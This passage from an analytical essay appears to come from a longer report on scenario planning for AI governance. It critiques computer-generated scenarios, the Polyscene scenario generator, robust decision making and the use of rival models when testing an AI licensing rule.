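A 2026 project proposal calls for similar work on AI governance, which its author had not seen anyone do. The author suggests writing open-source software that generates tens of thousands of futures, and perhaps setting up a consultancy to adapt it for individual think tanks.

The argument for using a computer is that the possibilities multiply quickly. In the proposal's main example, China could blockade Taiwan's chip exports, blockade the imports its factories need, or invade. The factories could then be destroyed, successfully defended, captured intact, or left idle because their workers stay at home. That makes 12 combinations. Three yes-or-no questions about American preparations, such as whether the government has stockpiled chips, bring the total to 96.

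The author compares this with the board game Othello. A player who prepares only for the likeliest sequence of moves has no plan once the opponent does something else. It would be better to test a general rule, such as keeping as many moves open as possible, in billions of simulated games and find out where it does badly. The comparison shows why the method is appealing, but policy is harder to simulate than Othello because nobody has exact rules for how governments would respond to an event such as a fire at a chip factory.

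The author recognises some of the dangers, such as several think tanks adapting the same basic model and all overlooking the same thing. But the author doubts that a subtle flaw could lead to terrible advice without policy experts becoming suspicious. This seems too optimistic. Experts will probably notice an absurd result, but they are less likely to notice that the model can't produce a certain kind of future.

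### Polyscene and the automatic generation of scenarios

*Polyscene* (Abdelwahed, Espasa and Meneguzzi, October 2026) presents a program that writes a set of scenarios without testing any policy. An analyst lists the actions that people, firms or states can take, what must be true before each action, and what it changes. The analyst also states what each actor wants and picks the "drivers", the facts that distinguish one future from another. The program then searches every chain of events up to a chosen length and returns one story for each combination of drivers it can reach.

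The program implements plausibility as a set of strict rules. Each event must be possible when it happens. Each step an actor takes must also serve the actor's aims, respond to something done to the actor, or prepare for a later step that does either. The steps must be causally connected, and nobody may act when the story has returned to an earlier situation. Events that no actor causes, such as a storm, must affect what someone does later. The story must also matter to the organisation and end differently from what the organisation expects.

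The researchers illustrate this with a simplified version of Shell's 1972 exercise. With at most three events, the program finds 14 possible chains, including one in which nothing happens. Its rules eliminate all but two. In one, war breaks out and oil producers impose an embargo. In the other, the producers' cartel splits and economic growth continues.

A larger test covered China, Iran, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States. The researchers defined 65 kinds of action and used news data and other records to describe relations between the countries on 1 January 2021. The drivers were whether each of the 15 pairs of countries was at war. With up to five events per story, the program produced eight scenarios. Across these, five of the pairs went to war. Three of the five fought within five years of that starting date: Russia and Ukraine, Iran and Israel, and Iran and the United States.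 The other two pairs, Iran and Ukraine, and Russia and the United States, did not. None of the ten pairs that stayed at peace in every scenario went to war.

The starting data already classed seven of the 15 pairs as tense or hostile, and those seven included all three wars. Someone who picked five of the seven at random would include all three wars 29% of the time. Picking five from all 15 would include them only about 2% of the time, but that baseline is too easy to beat because it ignores the starting data. The program therefore added little to what a reader of the news could have known in 2021. The researchers also chose the countries and wrote the actions after the wars had happened. They present the comparison as an illustration, not a standalone test.

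Some of the stories have the right outcome but strange events leading up to it. In the scenario that ends in a Russian attack on Ukraine, Russia masses forces beforehand, as it really did. But before the buildup, Ukraine appeals to Iran for help and threatens Russia. An official who used this story to choose signposts would have watched Ukraine's relations with Iran.

Abdelwahed and colleagues also generated scenarios for four shipping routes, using 17 kinds of event. In one Suez scenario, container ships avoid the canal because it is blocked. Container ships did avoid the canal from December 2023, but because of attacks on ships in the Red Sea. The Suez scenarios did not include the factory stoppages that followed in January 2024, because a stoppage requires at least six events in the model and the limit was five. In Panama, the shipping company Maersk responded to a drought by moving cargo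 by rail, which the program could not generate because the model did not include a railway.

The limit on length also works as a hidden judgment of plausibility. The program leaves out any future that takes too many steps, even though it doesn't rank stories by likelihood and so doesn't favour familiar futures in that way. The number of steps a future takes depends on how finely the analyst divides events. If "mobilise" and "attack" were a single action, for instance, more wars would fit into five events.

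The paper has no example from AI policy. To create one, the ministry would have to define actions such as "a developer applies for a licence" and "a developer keeps its best system for internal use", and state what developers want. If it wrote that they want only sales, the program would reject a story in which a company keeps its best system for research, unless the company did so in response to someone or it led to sales later. Because of that one line in the input file, the ministry would miss one of the main gaps in its rule.

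### Where theory remains

Robust decision making selects futures by how they affect a policy, not by how plausible they seem. Nobody has to choose three or five futures in advance, and the method can turn up one that every expert had dismissed. But it only partly frees scenarios from theory, because the computer searches only the futures that its model can produce.

Suppose the ministry's programmers share the British office's general assumption that more capable AI leads to higher adoption, and write it into the equations as a fixed link. Few runs, if any, will then combine automated research with slow adoption. The region with 150 failures disappears, and the licensing rule seems much safer, though the rule has not changed.

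The input ranges also depend on theory. Robalino and Lempert didn't let any technology spread faster than the fastest rates observed in the past. This was reasonable for energy technology, but a model of AI with the same restriction would exclude Transformation Economy and Take-Off, the two British scenarios in which AI spreads faster than any earlier technology.

Some results depend more than others on the ranges tested. The authority that can inspect four systems a month will have more than 12 waiting after a year whenever more than five applications arrive each month. If a backlog that large counts as failure, the rule fails in 20% of runs when officials test values spread evenly from one to six applications a month, and in 56% when they test values from one to ten. The threshold is five in both cases, so officials should pay more attention to the conditions under which a policy fails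 than to how often it fails in the sample. Coverage and density are also shares of a sample, so officials should not read a density of 83% as the probability of failure in the real world.

But even the breaking point depends on the equations, which hold inspectors' speed constant. If inspectors learned to use AI to test other AI systems, they might manage eight a month.

Analysts also have to choose how to define failure. If failure means that a dangerous system escapes inspection, the search leads to futures in which companies use such systems internally and in secret. If it means that inspections cost more than the harm they prevent, the search will probably lead to futures in which AI progress slows. Someone worried about monopoly would want to measure the largest developer's market share, and could get a third scenario from the same runs.

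### Rival models

The best reply is to run several models with different equations. Bankes recommended this because nobody can claim that any single model of an unpredictable system is the true one. The ministry could build one model in which capability drives adoption and another in which organisations need decades to change, and run the licensing rule 1,000 times in each. If the same conditions explain most of the failures in both models, officials can act on them without settling the dispute. If those conditions cover 75% of the failures in one model and 20% in the other, the ministry learns that the dispute matters to its decision.

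A study that tests policies with several models should report each model's results separately. If it pooled the runs from three models of rapid adoption and one of slow adoption, rapid adoption would get three-quarters of the weight only because more people had written models of it.

Running rival models makes theories easier to compare, but the analysis still depends on them. Bankes accepted that analysts can't examine every plausible model and must use their judgment to decide which cases to run. The models could also all share a mistake, as experts can.

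How useful this would be for AI depends on the question. A model of the inspection queue needs little more than arithmetic, and officials could build one in a week. For the speed of AI progress, growth models like those of Cunningham and colleagues suit exploration well, because analysts can vary the disputed numbers instead of arguing about them. But there is no record of AI research run mostly by machines, so analysts can't use one to rule out bad versions of these models. Fifty years of energy data still left a tenfold range of emissions, so a few years of data on AI will probably leave a wider one.

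Nobody has equations that deserve much trust for other questions, such as when a company would hide a dangerous system, how a rival government would respond to a licensing law, or how an accident would begin. Bankes warned that modellers tend to describe in detail whatever they know how to model and leave out the rest. The ministry could end up simulating its inspection queue in great detail while leaving out the systems that never enter it. It would do better to use computation for staffing, costs and the pace of adoption, and have people write and debate the scenarios about secrecy and international rivalry.
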